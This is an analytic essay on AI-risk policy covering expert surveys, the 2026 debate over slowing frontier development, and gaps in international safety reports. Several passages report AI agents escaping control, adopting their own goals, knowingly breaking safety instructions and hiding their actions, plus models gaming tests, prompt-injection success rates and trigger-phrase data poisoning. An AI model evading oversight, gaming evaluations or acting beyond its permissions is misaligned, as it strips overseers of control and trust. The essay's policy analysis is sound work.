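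A sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% because he expects governments to regulate it isn't an opponent of regulation. Citing his estimate as a reason not to regulate would be the same mistake as cancelling a mission to deflect an asteroid because forecasters, expecting the mission to succeed, think an impact is unlikely.

### What people with different forecasts agree on

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, asked 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices. For all but one practice, a majority at least somewhat agreed that labs should adopt it, even though such a varied group probably didn't share a single view of the risk. But it is easy to agree with an item on a list, and the same experts might well disagree over a law that made the practice compulsory and expensive.

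Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) came closer to what is needed. The think tank invited 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", meaning goals more specific than reducing extreme AI risk in general. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive, and described their overall plan for getting through its arrival safely.

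Asking people about funding a goal is a good way to find out whether they fear it will backfire. People who think a goal is harmful will object to others funding it, while those who think it is merely pointless may not. If people with similar risk estimates were split between enthusiasm for a goal and objections to it, their risk estimates couldn't explain the disagreement. The survey recorded the data needed to check this. Rethink Priorities released the results in a summary with conditions on sharing, so the comparison hasn't become a standard reference in public arguments about policy. The respondents came from a fairly small community concerned with AI's long-term effects, so agreement or disagreement among them may not hold among AI researchers or legislators.

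The clearest case of agreement between people with opposed forecasts is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025), a joint statement that lists what both sides accept. The two essays named in its title were published in April 2025 and had come to represent the extremes of the debate. *AI 2027*, by members of the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own research and rapidly overtaking humans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet.

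Both sides want developers of the most capable models to disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to test models during and at the end of training, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers. They want governments to hire enough technical experts to follow the industry and to watch for a company secretly using AI to improve its own AI very fast. They agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also support alignment research and controls that would still work on a model with the wrong goals.

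The statement doesn't call for a pause, a limit on computing power or restrictions on open-weight models. These are the measures the two sides disagree about in their other writings, and they would cost far more than an audit or a whistleblower law. This fits the break-even rule, since people with very different risk estimates should find it easier to agree on cheap measures. This is only mild support for the rule, because the statement was an attempt to find agreement and would leave out whatever prevented it.

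The two sides' forecasts for the next few years were also fairly similar. At a workshop in July 2025, some people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They all thought that AI able to do virtually everything the best humans can do would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* side held this view only narrowly, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. So the two sides agree on policy for a period in which they expect roughly the same world.

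They still disagree about what would work on much more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but that other kinds of control will also keep AI manageable. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. In an earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it set out to rebut six claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. This dispute over what would work comes from a dispute over how capable AI will become and how quickly. Kapoor and colleagues say they are working on ways to tell early which future is arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if such powerful AI were built and put to use within the next decade, their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed.

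People agree on broad aims more easily than on specific policies. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people meaningful control over their lives, and enough international stability to build that way of living. Ada and Ben could both accept these aims and still not know how to vote on the testing law.

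### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

Experts' estimates of a risk can shape their opinions of policies, but the influence can also run the other way. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy they associate with it.

Three of their four studies examined why American Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats about climate science. In one experiment, everyone read the same scientific claim about rising temperatures, followed by one of two remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans accepted the claim. When it relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55% did. The remedy made no difference to the Democrats. Campbell explained in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014)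 that the cure "can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

The fourth study found something similar on the left. Liberals worried more about violent intruders when told that gun control would reduce such violence than when told it would increase it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). The samples were small, and the researchers said larger ones would give a clearer picture. Campbell and Kay don't claim that aversion to a remedy explains the whole political divide.

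None of the four studies was about AI, so they don't show whether solution aversion affects beliefs about AI risk. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same evidence about AI risk, telling one that experts recommend a moratorium and the other that they recommend prizes for safety research, and then asking both how likely a catastrophe is. If the first group gave lower estimates, and especially if the gap was widest among people who dislike regulation, solution aversion would plausibly explain some of the spread in p(doom).

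Surveys are harder to interpret if people's policy views can shape their risk estimates. Suppose a new survey found that people who put the risk at 0.1% nearly all oppose a pause and people who put it at 20% nearly all want one. This wouldn't show that the risk estimates determine the policy views, because some opponents might have arrived at 0.1% because they disliked the pause, and some supporters at 20% because they already wanted to rein in technology companies. In that case, more evidence about the danger might change few minds, while a less objectionable measure might change both the opponents' votes and their risk estimates.

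### The argument over slowing down

The biggest public argument about an AI policy proposal in 2026 began on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies keep training their models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. People who replied often answered different questions.

Amodei gives two reasons to think the risk has grown. Since roughly the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster because it increasingly helps build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also showed a swarm of AI agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." That supports Amodei's diagnosis, but Outlook India's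 *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that it doesn't commit Musk to any particular policy.

Amodei's views on slowing AI development have depended on how much it would help, as well as on the size of the risk. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Musk signed the best-known call for a pause in 2023, so he and Amodei now agree on a kind of measure they disagreed about then.

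President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That is a claim about what the US would lose by slowing down, and perhaps also about the policy backfiring, if he thinks a Chinese lead would be more dangerous. He could make this claim whether he puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 20%. Alberto disagrees with Trump about the facts, because he thinks China is too far behind to take the lead if the US slows down.

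Much of the rest of the argument was about enforcement. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to admit them and agreed that a slower pace is needed. But Amodei thinks some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, partly because of competition law, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, backed independent auditors and asked for mechanisms "to make this more than just talk". He also warned against leaving control of AI to a handful of organisations.

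Karpf is the clearest example of someone who shares Amodei's worry but opposes his plan. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely and calls the present race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he objects to self-regulation, and notes that Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. A higher estimate of the risk would probably strengthen his objection, because more would then depend on whether the companies told the truth. Alberto also takes Amodei's concerns at face value, but he expects that the slowdown won't happen, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants it.

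Other critics attacked Amodei's motives. The Indian Express reports that the investor David Sacks quickly questioned them, and some readers called the essay marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. China's *Global Times* said the plan was meant to protect American dominance. Motives matter if the public has to take a company's word for how dangerous its models are or whether it has really slowed down. But a company can profit from a measure that works, so its motives don't show whether a slowdown would reduce the risk.

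None of these objections depends on the risk being small. The timing may explain this better than people's beliefs do, because the attack on Hugging Face was two months old and dismissing the danger would have been awkward. People who think the risk is negligible may also have seen no reason to reply. But convincing the critics quoted here that AI is more dangerous would not, by itself, answer their objections. Trump would still need a reason to think that slowing down wouldn't mean losing the race, and Karpf would still want someone other than the companies in charge.

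## Whether expert reports neglect evidence about measures

A legislator deciding how to vote on a slowdown or a testing law could consult the reports that international bodies have written about AI risk. A critic might say that these reports describe the dangers at length but neglect the evidence about what measures achieve. If that is true, the writers could correct it in their next edition. But if hardly any evidence exists, somebody has to produce it first.

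### The International AI Safety Report

The largest of these efforts is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the world's most cited computer scientists. The writers had full control over the content. Their job was to summarise the scientific evidence for policymakers, and they make no specific policy recommendations.

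The report gives risk management (pages 96 to 145) almost as much space as risks (pages 44 to 95), which is enough to refute the crudest version of the charge. One of its three guiding questions covers which approaches to risk management exist and how effective they are. In the summary of the first edition, from January 2025, the corresponding question covered only which mitigation techniques existed.

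Page counts can mislead, though, because a page explaining how incident reporting works counts the same as a page of evidence that it prevents incidents. The chapter on risk management has eight pages on why the task is difficult, 15 on current practices, 12 on technical safeguards, six on open-weight models and eight on making society more resilient.

Bengio and colleagues organise the report around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

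Governments need different evidence to judge the danger of acting early and the danger of waiting. With better evidence about the size of the risk, a government could judge how much it stands to lose by waiting, but it could still adopt a useless law. Yet the executive summary proposes to ease the dilemma by setting out what is known about AI *risks* as concretely as possible, so the charge that it neglects evidence about measures has some force here.

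The wording of the dilemma has improved since the first edition, which warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". A measure is unnecessary if the risk was small all along. The second edition instead warns that measures might be harmful, so it allows for the possibility that they backfire.

### Sorting the claims

The table sorts some of the main claims in the report's introduction and executive summary by the question each helps answer. The last column lists what someone voting on a particular measure would still need to know.

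| Question | What the 2026 report offers | What a legislator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the risk? | Current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control, but they are improving in relevant areas | The probability of a stated catastrophe over a stated period |
| Does the measure work? | Attacks on safeguards have become harder, but users still sometimes get harmful answers | How much harm the safeguards prevent |
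| Is it carried out? | 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most risk management is voluntary | Whether the companies do what their frameworks promise |
| Could it backfire? | Acting too early could lead to harmful measures | Which measures could do harm, and by what route |

The report is strongest on whether measures work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. They add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. This supports the security researcher's expectation that dangerous models would behave well during tests. The evidence should lower a legislator's estimate of the testing law's efficacy, but she can't tell from it whether to lower her estimate from 10% to 8% or to 0.1%.

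There is much less evidence about compliance. The existence of twelve safety frameworks doesn't show that companies follow them, because a company can publish a framework and ignore it. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause in the same month the report came out. A better measure would be the share of promised safeguards that outsiders can confirm, which is roughly what the study of companies' commitments to the White House tried to find.

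The introduction's only mention of backfire is the general warning in the table. The executive summary mentions that open-weight models benefit researchers and companies with few resources, but losing those benefits would be a drawback of restricting the models, not a backfire.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, is blunter in his foreword than the summary is. He calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature" and mentions their "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

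### Forecasts of capabilities, but not of safeguards

For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), both about what AI will be able to do. The scenarios for the period up to 2030 range from stagnation to faster progress. They could help a government plan, but they don't estimate what any safeguard or law would achieve.

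This looks like a missed opportunity, because the institute's 2025 study of epidemics had already asked forecasters to estimate the risk with and without a set of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues could have asked for similar pairs of estimates in each OECD scenario.

Suppose forecasters expect that, if AI progress is slow, there will be ten serious AI-assisted cyberattacks a year without a reporting law and nine with it. If progress is fast, they expect 40 without the law and 20 with it. The law then prevents 10% of attacks if progress is slow and 50% if it is fast, so it does more good in the more dangerous scenario. If the percentages were reversed, the law would prevent five attacks a year in the slow scenario and only four in the fast one. Readers can't tell which case holds from a forecast of capabilities alone.

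A reasonable argument for forecasting capabilities first is that in 2030 anyone will be able to check what AI can do and score the forecasters. A forecast of a law's effect is harder to score because it compares outcomes with and without the law, and only one of these can be observed. If parliament passes the law, nobody sees how many attacks there would have been without it. Governments could reduce this problem by asking forecasters about measures that some countries adopt and others don't.

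### The update on safeguards

In November 2025, between the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, the same team published an update devoted entirely to safeguards and risk management, which also counts against the charge of neglect. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) admit that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between uses.

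Their clearest figure concerns "prompt injection", which they describe as giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Developers report that these attacks succeed less often than they used to, but attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts would fail half the time against someone who tries ten times, and 97% of the time against someone who tries 50 times. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they could succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

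The update also has some evidence that removing dangerous material from the training data works better against complex behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. That is encouraging for anyone mainly worried about catastrophes. But some research suggests that getting around safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Estimates of how well a safeguard works may therefore go out of date within a year or two.

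All of this evidence is about how models behave. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge important gaps in the evidence about how well safeguards work in the real world. They attribute these gaps partly to the speed of AI development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), is franker than the International AI Safety Report about how little anyone knows about policy. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.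 Some instruments include no means of measurement, and others track only inputs, such as money spent or people trained. The panel calls the evidence of real-world effectiveness "thin" and warns that governance could become symbolic.

The UN panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is less independent confirmation than it seems. Bengio leads both efforts, and the panel cites the report when it describes the evidence dilemma and when it calls current governance insufficient.

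The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but the panel does favour some policies. It recommends combining binding law with voluntary standards, and it calls a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists a promising option. In its chapter on democracy, it says the most urgent change required is a shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. The panel doesn't estimate what any of these steps would achieve. Its mandate evidently didn't stop it from expressing preferences, so the mandate can't be the only reason the estimates are missing.

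On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first short thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the brief, the default interpretation is that OpenAI's agents escaped because people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

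If people neglected well-known precautions, better enforcement, such as an inspector with a checklist, might have prevented the attack. But if agents can understand safeguards and plan around them, the risk is harder to reduce, and a company that passes the inspection may be little safer. The panel takes both interpretations seriously but doesn't say how much each problem contributed. It also reviews methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, warns that these may not be enough for more capable agents.

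The brief recommends combining several layers of safeguards, as the November update did. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed in the same incident. If each of four layers fails 20% of the time, all four fail together once in 625 attempts if their failures are independent, but once in five if one weakness defeats them all. The attack shows that a single group of agents can get through several layers, which is a reason both to add layers and to doubt the 1-in-625 figure. One incident can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

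The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate them, which is the document a legislator would most want. It doesn't appear to have published the brief yet. According to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, another annual report will come out in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

### Why the evidence is missing

Ignorance of the research is unlikely to explain any neglect in the International AI Safety Report. Its writing group includes Sayash Kapoor and Stephen Casper, one of the researchers who tested the filtering of training data. Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich are senior advisers, and Dietterich made much the same charge against a survey of AI researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reviewed a draft. These people and companies know the evidence about safeguards, and several have strong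 reasons to want it included. The best example of neglect is the decision to commission forecasts of capabilities but not of safeguards, where the authors left out a method rather than existing results.

Expert reports contain little evidence about measures more because little exists than because they neglect it. The International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, but the European Commission didn't get its powers to fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the report couldn't have assessed their enforcement.

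The UN panel's treatment of other subjects supports this explanation, because the panel uses studies of real-world outcomes when they exist. It reports that AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that this saved patients' sight because an existing care network provided follow-up treatment. On jobs, it reports a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but near-zero effects in Denmark. Under the same mandate, the panel found nothing comparable to report about AI laws. Health programmes are a safer subject than laws, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it points to a shortage of studies more than a lack of interest.

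Evidence about measures is scarce partly because developers choose not to release all of it. They know how many dangerous requests they block and how often their agents break rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. A law requiring companies to release such figures would make other measures easier to evaluate, even if it prevented no harm itself.

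The mandates matter too, though less. An early draft of the UN panel's mandate called for assessments of the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI, as quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). None of those four words refers to the effects of policies, but the panel still wrote about governance. The General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's remit, however, so the panel cannot assess some arms-control measures.

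The panel's consensus rule may have had more influence. Ressa said that the panel required broad scientific agreement before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The rule is a sensible way to protect a new body's reputation, but it works badly for questions about whether policies reduce risk. If half the members thought that testing removes a tenth of the risk and half thought it removes none, the panel would have no agreed finding, even though legislators need to know about the disagreement. The panel's mandate does allow it to document disagreements.

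### How climate scientists assess policies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change shows that a scientific body can assess policies without prescribing them. Its rules require its reports to be neutral about policy but allow them to cover facts relevant to particular policies. It has a separate working group on ways to limit climate change.

In its 2022 report, that group estimated that economic and regulatory policies were avoiding emissions equivalent to at least 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. World emissions were about 59 billion tonnes in 2019, so the policies had an efficacy of at least 1.8 / (59 + 1.8), or about 3%. The group also cited an estimate that climate laws had avoided 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, which implies an efficacy of nearly 10%. The two figures cover different policies and come from different methods. Even so, readers can see from them roughly how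 much the policies have achieved and how uncertain that is, whereas no report on AI offers similar estimates for measures to reduce AI risk.

Critics think the IPCC could learn far more from past policies. In *Learning about climate change solutions in the IPCC and beyond* (2017), Jan Minx and colleagues argue that policymakers increasingly want assessments of solutions, but social scientists have rarely combined individual policy studies in systematic reviews. Without such reviews, the IPCC's authors have to summarise a huge literature themselves, and their choice of studies can affect their conclusions.

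A later systematic study, *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024) by Annika Stechemesser and colleagues, examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and found 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply. Its method detects only large, sudden drops, so it doesn't show that the other policies failed. But the results do suggest that the number of policies a country adopts is a poor guide to what they achieve, and the same is probably true of AI safety frameworks.

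AI researchers can't simply copy this method. Governments measure emissions every year, and an effective climate policy should change the figure. But nobody can measure the annual probability of an AI catastrophe, and counts of smaller incidents may not rise and fall with it.

Slowness is another obstacle. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's AI panel cites a finding that the length of some software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double 10 to 21 times during one IPCC assessment, and an evaluation of a safeguard could describe models that no one uses any more. The AI panel can publish thematic briefs much faster, but these get less scientific scrutiny. The planned brief on governance will probably have to be checked less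 thoroughly to be up to date.

### Starting from the options

*Science and Decisions* (2009), a US National Research Council report, examined how the Environmental Protection Agency assesses the risks of pollution and chemicals. The agency's assessments had become very slow, and its work on the solvent trichloroethylene had been under way since the 1980s. The report recommended that the agency instead begin by listing the options for dealing with a problem, and then design the assessment to compare them. This would let the agency stop once more detail wouldn't help it choose.

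The International AI Safety Report proceeds in the opposite order, from capabilities to risks to ways of managing them, which can separate related facts. Its summary of biological risks says that it remains hard to assess how far material barriers hold attackers back. The answer affects both the size of the risk and the choice between measures. If attackers mostly fail because they can't get the materials, screening DNA orders protects the most important barrier, and filtering a chatbot's answers may add little. An assessment designed around those two measures would address this question first.

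Starting from the options also shows how precise the evidence needs to be. For the range of risk estimates used earlier, the size of the risk affects the vote on the testing law only if the law's efficacy is between 0.08% and 4%. An assessor therefore doesn't need to know whether the efficacy is 10% or 30%, and she should pay for a better risk estimate only if the efficacy is between those two limits.

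The council's approach suits an agency with a limited set of legal powers. It is harder to apply to a report for every member of the United Nations, since some options, such as restricting exports of advanced chips, are open to the United States but not to most other countries. Authors who settle on a list of options too early may also miss a better one. An international report could still choose a few measures that many governments are considering, such as required testing, incident reporting and screening of DNA orders, and assess them all the same way.

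### Whether judging measures politicises a report

Governments might stop trusting a scientific report if it judged their policies. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that scientific bodies of this kind need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority when the two are out of balance. The UN panel has members from the United States and China. A finding that American chip controls reduce the risk, or that they increase it, would please one government and anger the other.

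Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that they had removed about three quarters of his part of the summary because they would approve only text that no government found uncomfortable. The full chapter remained intact, but far fewer people read it than the summary.

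The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel are better protected, because their authors have the final say over the text. Governments can still pressure them, for instance through nominations and funding, and authors may avoid a sensitive subject without being asked.

People who want reports to assess measures can reply that estimating how well a measure works is different from recommending it. Medicine has long separated the two. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, tells its authors to report how well a treatment works and how certain the evidence is, and to leave recommendations to others. A report on AI could do the same for the testing law, giving findings that both supporters and opponents of the law could accept. It might state that testers found 45 of 50 planted dangers in older models and 20 of 50 in newer ones, that no study has followed the results through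 to actual harm, and that experts disagree about whether developers would hide their most dangerous models.

The reply doesn't remove politics entirely, because somebody has to choose which measures to assess and which harms to count. A report that examined only the drawbacks of regulation would be slanted even if all its figures were right. But authors make similar choices when they decide which risks to cover. They can limit the problem by publishing their reasons for choosing each measure, giving separate results for different harms, and leaving out any verdict on whether a measure is worthwhile. Whether a test lowers a risk from 10% to 8% is a very hard factual question, but deciding if that reduction justifies a year's delay depends partly on what people value, and a parliament can make that decision itself.
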